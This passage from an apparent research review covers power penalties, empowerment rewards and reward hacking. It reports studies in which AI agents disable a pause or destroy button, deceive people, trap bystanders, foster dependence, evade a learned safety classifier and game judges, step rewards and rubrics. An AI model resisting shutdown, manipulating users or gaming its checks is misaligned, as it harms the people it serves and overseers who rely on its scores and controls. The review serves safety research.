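This protection weakens quickly in larger groups. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one loses their last choice and the other two rise to eight options each, the sum falls to 1.25, and the robot prefers the result. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the protection holds against gains by k other people, each starting with two options, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last choice against gains by a million others would therefore require a ξ of about 20, and the robot would then care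 about almost nobody except the least powerful.

The robot adds up U over time with a discount factor, and an η above 1 discourages it from giving people a lot of power at one time and very little at another. It maximises this total only "softly", so it usually but not always picks the action with the highest value. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if the metric misses something important about power.

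The 2026 paper derives formulas of this kind from a set of requirements. For example, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase a person's power, and adding a person with unlimited power must not change the total. The paper proves that formulas meeting such requirements must have a certain shape. The proofs can't show that the resulting number matches real power, because that also depends on the list of goals and on the robot's model of the world.

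### A robot, a key and a locked door

The 2025 paper tests the metric in one gridworld. A person wants to reach a green square behind a locked door that they can't open. The robot doesn't know about the green square and treats every open square as a possible goal. It learns by a form of Q-learning. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This shows that the reward can produce useful help without any information about the person's goal. It hardly tests gaming, because the robot had no obvious way to increase the score except by opening the door, and the formula for weighing people against each other had no effect with only one person in the level. Heitzig and Potham ran no simulations for the 2026 paper and left them to a companion paper.

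### Side effects that Heitzig and Potham expect

Both papers warn that the robot may gain more power than the people it helps. For example, if it does research and shares the results, it may be the only one to understand some of them. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this imbalance is a problem when human power is rising too.

The robot might also deceive people about each other. Suppose villagers would all keep a shared well clean if they expected their neighbours to do the same, but most are inclined to cheat. The robot could leave everyone with more options by convincing them that their neighbours are honest than by telling them the truth. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty on the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts.

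They also expect the robot to resist some forms of human control. In a small model from the 2026 paper, a person may have a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either one. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because the robot's destruction would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use one of the buttons or would lose too much power without its help.

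That last condition is troubling because it becomes easier to meet as people grow more dependent on the robot. If the robot provided more help, or people forgot how to manage without it, the gap between their power with the robot and without it would widen, giving the robot more reason to disable the pause button.

The button result is a proposition about a toy model. The 2026 paper offers the claims about deception and the robot's own power as hypotheses, without formal analysis. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that any of these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases total human power. But the robot acts on its estimate of that total, so if it overestimates how well people can use what it gives them, it may deceive them or refuse to be paused while their real power falls.

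Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this danger. They warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. Neither paper reports a trained agent that exploited such an error.

### Assistants that take power from bystanders

Heitzig and Potham's formula is meant to include everyone, but most earlier work on empowering assistants considered only the person being helped. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to a bystander. Their gridworlds contain an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some levels they must touch a key first. In the main examples they share a goal square and can stand on it together, so one person's success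 doesn't prevent the other's.

The assistant doesn't know anyone's goal and learns by trial and error to increase the user's options. Yang and colleagues tried four measures of those options:

- an estimate of empowerment that assumes the user moves at random
- how widely the user's final positions vary
- how many different states the user can reach
- how unpredictable the user's final state is.

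The assistant's abilities also varied across the four levels. In one, it walks around and can push or pull boxes, and in another it can only push them. In the other two, it has no body and can move any box, and in one of these it can also freeze the bystander for four time steps.

The bystander lost empowerment in all four levels, whichever measure the assistant maximised. In the first level, the assistant pushed a box to where it trapped the bystander in a hallway. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had only stepped aside. In the level with freezing, the assistant froze the bystander increasingly often during training, although its reward didn't include the bystander. The two people can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander is probably less likely to get in the user's way.

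To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first level by moving the key and the goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. However, all 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant never sees the goals, so the versions nearly repeat one situation. Yang and colleagues designed that situation with a narrow passage and a user who starts out trapped. The result therefore holds for most of the goal positions they tried, but the 96% doesn't measure how common it would be elsewhere.

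They also prove a general condition for a bystander to lose power. The trained assistant must choose harmful actions more often than some reference assistant does, and the extra harm must exceed any benefit to the bystander from the rest of its behaviour. This condition does little more than add up harms and benefits. The simulations are more informative because they show that trained assistants do choose harmful actions.

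The most effective remedy was to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 versions where the bystander had lost power, and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues add that the method would be hard to use with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

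Limiting the assistant's abilities worked less well. The assistant that could push boxes but not pull them gave the user less help and harmed the bystander about as much.

The user did gain options, so these assistants didn't inflate the user's score, but the assistants also gained control over a bystander whom the measure left out. Heitzig and Potham's formula would count the bystander, and it discourages unequal trades more strongly than a plain sum does. But the robot must first recognise everyone whose power matters, and Heitzig and Potham expect that deciding who counts as human may become a problem in very large settings.

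### Advice that makes people rely on it

An agent can also gain influence without blocking anyone's way. Oberman models an AI that can only give advice. Its influence is the fraction r of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and its own messages change that fraction:

r′ = (1 − δ)r + b(1 − r)

Here r′ is the person's reliance after the message, δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and b is how much the message builds it. For example, a driver may stop checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

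The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher. A flattering message that builds dependence gets slightly less approval in the current round than the most helpful answer, but it raises approval in every later round.

In his numerical example, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1, and the first one raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. Each later round then brings an extra 0.01 in approval, discounted with γ = 0.95. These gains add up to 0.097 over a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 over 16, so building reliance increases total approval only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds. If the relationship has no end and reliance never fades, the best policy is to send 64 such messages in a row and then stop, at which point the person follows the advice 47% of the time.

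Oberman proves the general rule behind this switch for an adviser that maximises approval, using a computer only to check numerical examples. He didn't train an AI system or study people, though he relates the result to manipulation that language models learn from user feedback. The theorem assumes that reliance raises approval. The model also allows a person only to follow the advice or to act as if they had never heard it. It doesn't cover, for example, a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there must be traffic ahead and then picks a different road.

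In the model, a common safety check is uninformative because every message passes it automatically. A designer might certify before deployment that no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, but this is true even after reliance has grown from almost nothing to almost complete.

A fixed limit on reliance, imposed from outside, bounds how much control the person loses, but the bound can be loose. With γ = 0.95, a limit of 3% guarantees only that the person's loss is at most 12 out of a possible 20. A limit also does not undo past harm. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser can steer the world into a bad state that nobody can leave. With reliance at 3%, the chance of still being in the good state after 100 rounds is about 5%.

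Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, as the 15-round session shows, but it doesn't limit how much reliance can grow within a long session. Neither safeguard addresses the skills people lose through disuse, which Oberman leaves out of the model.

### Power that depends on the agent's cooperation

The advice model raises the question of whether any reward based on human power should count abilities that people have only while the agent cooperates. Suppose a person can reach two goals alone and eight with a robot that carries out orders. Heitzig and Potham's measure calculates the person's chances of reaching each goal from what the robot plans to do. If the robot plans to obey, the person's power rises from 1 bit to 3, and the robot earns a higher reward. The robot also gains the ability to take away six of the eight goals at any time.

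The robot has therefore gained influence while measured human power still looks good, and it didn't have to hide anything. An agent with a power penalty has to find a gap in the measure to gain influence and keep a good score, for example by building a subagent. With a reward for human power, the agent's growing influence affects the score only if it lowers people's measured power.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the robot a reason to limit itself. A person can plan better if they know how the robot will respond, so the robot gains by making binding commitments, such as labelling a button with what it will do. A robot that can't break its commitments has less arbitrary power over people. However, this requires a way to make the commitments binding, which Heitzig and Potham assume exists.

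Oberman measures human power differently, as the value a person could guarantee whatever the adviser said. He considers an adviser that always recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person is no worse off in practice, but the value they can guarantee shrinks as they rely more on the adviser, because it could change its recommendations at any time. By this standard, the person with the robot can count only on the two goals they can reach alone.

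A reward based on guarantees would remove the robot's incentive to make people depend on it, but it would also remove much of its incentive to help. In Oberman's model, relying on advice can never raise the guarantee above what the person could achieve alone from the same state. The adviser could earn a reward only by leading to a state where the person can do more without it.

As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if there were a small chance that it would start acting at random or even against people's power. Suppose this chance is 1% and a hostile robot would block only the six goals that need its help. The person's chance of reaching each of those goals falls to 0.99, and their measured power falls from 3 bits to 2.98. The robot would then prefer giving the person eight goals they can reach alone to giving them eight that mostly depend on it. But it would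 still choose the eight that mostly depend on it over seven that the person can reach alone, which are worth 2.81 bits.

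## Recorded cases in games, simulators and robots

Researchers have recorded agents exploiting auxiliary rewards and limits since the 1990s. None of the cases below involves a power penalty, so they are relevant to power penalties only by analogy. The analogy is closer in some cases than in others, depending on how the auxiliary term failed.

### Progress rewards collected in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a particular place. A learner that keeps falling over almost never arrives, so it learns very little from a reward for arriving. As FF (2021) recounts in the study notes *Reward Shaping*, the program therefore received a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal, but it lost nothing by riding away, so riding in circles earned more reward than reaching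 the goal.

Suppose the bonus is one point for each metre gained, so riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points. One lap of a circle 20 metres across takes the bicycle about 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres back. Each lap therefore earns about 20 points, and six laps earn more than the trip to the goal. If the bicycle also lost a point for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing. Leaving discounting aside, this is how the shaping theorem described earlier rules out such loops. FF describes the mechanism second-hand and gives no figures, so it is unclear from this account how many training runs went this way.

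OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The post is a first-hand account, but it doesn't give the number of agents OpenAI trained or how many of them circled.

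Krakovna and colleagues later called the targets a shaping reward. That fits if the real goal is to finish the race, as a human player would assume. But the points appear to have been the agent's entire reward, so the boat is a less exact example of a failed auxiliary term than the bicycle. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention that other researchers saw agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist repeat a poor route that kept giving them a small reward.

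A power penalty could fail like this if the designer rewarded an agent for giving up power but didn't penalize it for taking the power back. A robot could then keep earning reward by repeatedly putting down a key and picking it up again.

### Novelty rewards and the noisy television

Designers often add a reward for novelty so that an agent will explore. In the original version, from 1991, the agent predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of its error. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent moves on. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that a flaw soon appeared in environments with randomness. Random events never become predictable, so they keep producing reward. The usual example is a television that shows random pictures.

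Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, explain why better prediction doesn't help. They define the bonus as −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what actually happened. With a perfect model, the average bonus is the entropy of the event, which is a measure of its randomness. If a television has 32 equally likely channels, each press of the remote control earns log₂ 32, or 5 bits, however long the agent has watched. A corridor that the agent knows well earns close to zero. (In the experiments, they used the squared prediction error, which has the same weakness.)

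Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching it. With that reward alone, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial. With the novelty bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

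Burda and colleagues built the television as a controlled demonstration because they had not seen the effect in their video games, which included 48 Atari games. The result shows that the trap works on a trained agent, and the games give some evidence that it doesn't arise in every environment.

Some of the remedies have limitations. One early idea was to reward the agent only while its errors were shrinking. Another was to have the agent ignore whatever it couldn't affect, which should filter out a television that changes by itself. This filter failed on the television in the maze because the agent held the remote control. Counting how often the agent has visited each state reliably avoided noisy televisions in small gridworlds, but isn't feasible in many environments with a large number of states.

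Some measures of power have the same weakness. In the gridworlds with a bystander, one of the four proxies for a user's options was how unpredictable the user's final state was. An assistant could in principle raise this measure by making the user's surroundings more random, without giving the user any more choice.

### Leaving the game, stalling and dying

A penalty on every step gives an agent a reason to end the episode early. Burda and colleagues note that an agent that receives only negative rewards and can end the episode will try to do so as fast as possible. For a power penalty this may be harmless, because an agent that ends its episode usually gives up its influence too. It is more worrying if the agent can leave the area where the penalty applies and keep acting.

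In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. On each step after a preparation phase, the hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Pan and colleagues report that without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. The designers had assumed the hiders would stay in the play area, but the reward didn't require it, so the hiders didn't need to build a hiding place.

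Baker and colleagues gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If an agent gets this penalty on every step outside, a hidden agent there scores −9, which is worse than the −1 for being seen inside. In describing the environment, they say only that the penalty keeps behaviour within a reasonable space. The report that agents ran outside the square comes from a one-sentence summary by Pan and colleagues, who don't say how many teams did it.

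Pan and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. But they rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running. The plane then had nothing to shoot at or crash into, so it did very well on both counts.

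In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent gained points by dying. If it dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew about this exploit when Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to stop it in *Trial without Error*. A person watched the agent for 4.5 hours, blocked any action that was about to lose a life on Level 1 and penalized the agent for trying it. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

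At first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames, it began to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the classifier failed to detect the danger because this position looks so different from the others. The death rate rose to nearly that of an unsupervised agent, about one death in 200 frames. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training labels, which cut the average death rate over training from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000.

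The new way of dying resembles a gamed power penalty much more than the original exploit does. The designers had added a penalty that depended on a detector, and the agent found, by trial and error and without any information about the detector, a form of the forbidden behaviour that it didn't recognise. The case is unusually well documented, with death rates, training curves and videos. The detector also failed in other ways, which caused a few spikes in the death rate before the agent found this exploit, but a test that stopped after 10 million frames would have missed the exploit itself.

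An agent can also break a limit without exploiting a loophole. Saunders and colleagues also penalised an agent in the game Pong for moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, with a penalty larger than anything it could gain by doing so. The agent never stopped altogether, even though it incurred the full penalty each time. In a related test, attempts fell to zero when the researchers turned off learning and had the agent always take its most probable action. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting how bad the penalty was and had to learn it again.

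### A limit on growth that the growth got around

The closest recorded parallel to a gamed power penalty comes from digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves with random changes and the better copiers become more common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how such programs cope with a high mutation rate, and needed to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He therefore measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent.

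Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise again. The surviving organisms seemed not to replicate in the test, but they replicated faster than their ancestors in the main environment. Ofria's first repair slowed the rise but did not stop it. The limit held once he tracked each lineage's actual replication rate and removed any lineage that outpaced its ancestors.

This fits the pattern of a gamed power penalty, in which the measure stays low while what it stands for grows. It also resembles Armstrong's robot, whose subagent holds back only in the situation that the penalty simulates. Armstrong's robot has to understand the penalty formula, but the organisms didn't need to understand anything, because the test removed every fast replicator that copied itself quickly there and left the ones that slowed down.

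Ofria's case is only partly parallel to a power-seeking penalty in reinforcement learning. His rule was a strict filter, so no organism could accept a penalty in exchange for a gain elsewhere. Selection also favours fast replication directly, while a reinforcement learning agent gains from power only as far as power helps with its task. An evolving population contains many variants at once, whereas reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy. But both methods keep whatever passes the check. Ofria co-wrote the paper, so the account is first-hand, but it is a short anecdote that omits how many populations he ran and how much their replication rates rose.

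Lehman and colleagues also report that GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, produced programs that slept forever. GenProg had a limit on processor time to prevent runaway computation, and the sleeping programs used no processor time. These programs were useless, but the limit did restrict their use of resources as intended.

Fixing a flawed measure often reveals another flaw. The researcher Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity got. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of whichever block had started lowest. Evolution produced a creature with a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. This counted as nearly a tenfold improvement in jumping.

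### When more capable agents do worse

These cases suggest that better learners find more loopholes. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving agents of different ability the same flawed rewards. They used four simulated environments: road traffic in which the agent controls some of the cars, an epidemic in which it sets the level of social distancing, the game Riverraid, and a diabetic patient whose insulin it controls. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a deliberate flaw, trained agents on the proxies, and scored them on a separate "true" reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.

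| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Cost to health counts too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
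| Riverraid | Movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty on shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Only one of the four proxies that gave something the wrong weight lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too small an area. This fits the earlier argument that a wrong λ is less harmful than a wrong proxy, although nine cases are too few to settle it.

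The clearest sudden shift came from the proxy that rewarded average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which can raise the average speed. For example, with 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, the average is 28 metres per second if merging slows every car to 28. If the car on the ramp stands still and the others drive at 30, the average is about 28.6.

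Pan and colleagues varied the agents' ability in three other ways. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that gave movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell, even though this proxy had caused no drop when only network size varied. More precise control of the cars lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the epidemic simulation. The proxy reward hardly changed in these last two experiments, so they are weaker evidence of gaming.

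Some of the "true" rewards are also debatable. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because people might resent restrictions before they see much illness. In the insulin simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but at a higher total cost. Many patients would prefer that treatment. The car on the ramp is a better example because a designer is unlikely to want it there.

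Of the flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues checked, all but average speed were positively correlated with the true reward. The correlation was weaker for fully trained agents than for agents at the start of training, so a designer who checks a proxy for power on an untrained agent may overestimate how well it tracks power.

The sudden shifts are a problem for anyone who plans to extrapolate from tests of a penalty on small agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on one of the traffic tasks, and every detector in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one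 task.

Unexpected strategies can also appear late in training. In the hide-and-seek game, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area after more than 100 million episodes, and Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. After 380 million episodes, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground.

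### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

The DeepMind researchers collected about 60 examples, but nobody counts the uneventful training runs, so the examples could come from 600 runs or from six million. Lehman and colleagues called for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They think that a badly chosen measure is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises researchers, but that claim doesn't cover how many experiments contain a surprise.

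There are also more cases than the known ones. Lehman and colleagues say that most such results were never published, because researchers saw them as obstacles, fixed the bug and moved on. Since striking cases are overrepresented and ordinary ones go unreported, readers can't tell from the catalogue whether the true rate is high or low.

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from clever to undesirable and say there is no objective way to tell them apart, so it isn't always clear what to count. Stories also change as people retell them. People have described the boat's score as a shaping reward, and they could easily retell the Road Runner case as an agent that died to escape a penalty, when it was collecting points.

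A more systematic method is to pick a set of reward functions and examine all of them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. This shows how common flaws are in one field, but not how often agents exploited them. The five failures out of nine in Pan and colleagues' study don't show how often failures arise in practice either, because the researchers built the flaws themselves.

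A catalogue is least informative about the failures that matter most for a power penalty, because they are hard to notice. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong when the boat was on fire or the bicycle was going in circles. An agent that gamed a power penalty well would have a low penalty and might look as if it were doing its task. Ofria noticed that his organisms were evading his limit only because he was still recording how fast they replicated in the main environment. If he had looked only at the test, he would have concluded that the limit worked.

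## Auxiliary rewards in the training of language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the model's answer is the action, and the reward is a score for that answer. None of the reward terms described below measures power, so they are again only an analogy for power-seeking penalties. But the evidence is better than the anecdotes about boats and bicycles in one respect, because researchers can score the same answers with a second measure throughout training and report how far the two scores diverge.

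Four kinds of auxiliary reward term are common. A KL penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Length and format terms affect an answer's length and layout. Step rewards score each step of the model's reasoning. A judge, usually another language model, grades the whole answer, often against a rubric (a list of criteria written for that prompt). Step rewards and judges' grades are sometimes the entire reward, and then they are less like a power penalty, which always competes with a task reward.

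### What a KL penalty leaves exploitable

A KL penalty is hard to game directly because it is computed from the model's own probabilities rather than from a judgment of its answer. However, the model can still exploit the rest of the reward while staying close to the reference model.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much exploitation remains under a KL penalty. In one test, a known reward function stood for true quality while the model trained on a proxy for it. Without any restraint, the final proxy score was 1.86 points above the true score. The penalty cut this gap by about a quarter, to 1.42. In another test, the model had learned to refuse harmless requests because refusing looked safe. The penalty lowered these refusals from 23.4% to 18.2%, but the model also refused slightly fewer of the requests it should have refused.

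The reported results cover only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have done better. Still, the result fits the theory. Ordinary models already pad their answers and refuse too much, so penalizing departures from an ordinary model does little to discourage either behavior.

### Penalties and rewards for length

Long answers are expensive, so developers often penalise length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form:

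reward = 1 − cL if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Here L is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model writes in) and c is a small number that works like the penalty weight λ. Applying the penalty only to correct answers can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose c is 0.0001, and a model can either reason for 4,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or guess in 100 tokens and be right 45% of the time. With the formula above, reasoning earns 0.48 on average and guessing about 0.45. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, reasoning would earn 0.40 and guessing 0.44, so training would favour guessing.

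*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a failure of length penalties in a model that produces search queries. An answer may be short because the user's intention is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input, and a plain length penalty treats both cases alike. Under continued pressure from the penalty, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to produce good queries without reasoning. The report also argues against rewarding an exact length, since a model could reach the target by repeating itself.

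Restricting the penalty to correct answers isn't a complete fix. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining length penalties with correctness rewards often lowers performance, and *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model's ability. Some developers therefore tie the penalty to accuracy. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), one method switches the penalty off when accuracy drops, and another keeps adjusting the penalty's weight. This works for length because the developer can check the answers. To adjust a power penalty in the same way, a designer would need a separate check on power.

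*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models also exploited rewards meant to encourage longer, more complex reasoning. Length was a poor proxy to begin with, because the model's wrong answers were on average much longer than its correct ones. When the researchers rewarded signs of complex reasoning instead, they counted at most 20 of them, so that the model wouldn't learn merely to write the keywords.

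### Rewards for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which should help a language model that rarely reaches the right answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with these scores as its only reward. They ran the experiment with two process reward models.

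With one, called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To find out what had improved, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% survived the rewording, but it doesn't show that the mathematics improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

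With the other process reward model, Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen checks for the first mistake, and it found none because the sentence contained no mathematics.

Earlier checks had exposed Skywork's weaknesses more clearly than Qwen's. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of the Qwen model and a larger Skywork model by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search succeeded easily against the small Skywork model but failed against Qwen. In training, however, the model being trained learned to exploit Qwen's scores almost at once. A power measure could likewise withstand such an attack and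 still fail in training, because the attack only looks for ways to raise the scores of bad solutions, while a model in training can stop writing solutions altogether.

Models can also exploit the way a designer combines the step scores. A solution with four sound steps that score 1 and one doubtful step that scores 0.2 averages 0.84. Adding fifteen trivial but correct steps raises the average to 0.96. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models inflated the number of steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. With a different method and no penalty on steps, they reduced their solutions to a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that models produced one enormous step in one case and, in another, irrelevant replies such as birthday wishes, or no text at all.

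Adding a reward for correct final answers helped, but it wasn't always enough. In one run in *Stop Summation* with doubled step rewards, reward and accuracy collapsed at training step 365. This case is closer to a power penalty than the others because the auxiliary term was competing with a task reward and its weight was too high.

### Rubrics and judges

For a medical question or an essay, no program can check the answer, so a judge model grades it against a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge credits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models from different companies then graded the answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge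 had newly credited and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The high starting figures with the weak judge partly reflect ordinary error, so the rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level. The rise is not conclusive, because the share also goes up when real improvements run out. However, the weak judge's scores kept climbing sharply while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger models exploited the weak judge to a similar degree.

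The judges most often erred by crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferring a claim that was not in the answer, or accepting something on roughly the right topic. Both judges made these kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one.

Better judging didn't solve the second problem they found. Capable judges preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content. A power penalty could fail in the same two ways. The estimates of the agent's attainable utility for the chosen goals might be wrong. Even if they are right, the list of goals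 might leave out the ability that matters, and improving the estimates wouldn't fix that.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which independently judged quality rose and then fell while the training score kept rising. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the gap between the two widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On a set of research questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in the judge couldn't explain the fall, because it would shift the whole curve up or down by the same amount.

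### Planting a known flaw

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's flaws in advance, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added known flaws in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They raised a judge's score by 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature. They tested four such features: certain words, a fixed layout, a blessing, and self-praise. They tried each one on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases.

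The self-praise bonus reduced performance the most. A model trained on medical questions without any bonus scored 47.4 on HealthBench. One trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training. Some of the models that exploited a bonus lost little on a general test in which another language model compares answers, so a designer who ran only that test could have missed the problem.

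Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature was already associated with good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, the rewarded words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise was initially more common in bad answers, and exploitation began only around step 478. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible because training reinforces whatever accompanies success. For a power penalty, it would mean that the first loopholes to appear tend to be those that also help with the task, like the disguised seizure of control in the earlier example.

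Correcting a judge with expert labels doesn't necessarily remove its flaws. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested their theory on writing clinical notes and on a task where a model could earn reward by telling users what they wanted to hear. Models still exploited the judge when experts labeled ordinary answers, but did so less when the labeled answers were chosen by the researchers' sampling method.

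### A veto on harmful influence

The closest case to a gamed influence penalty is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). They trained a language model to get good ratings from users and had a judge remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully toward users. In one setting, the model stopped lying to users and began steering them instead.

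The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model towards the ones with especially good ratings and away from the ones with especially bad ratings, and started again with the new model. They used four settings:

- Therapy: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gives a good rating for encouragement.
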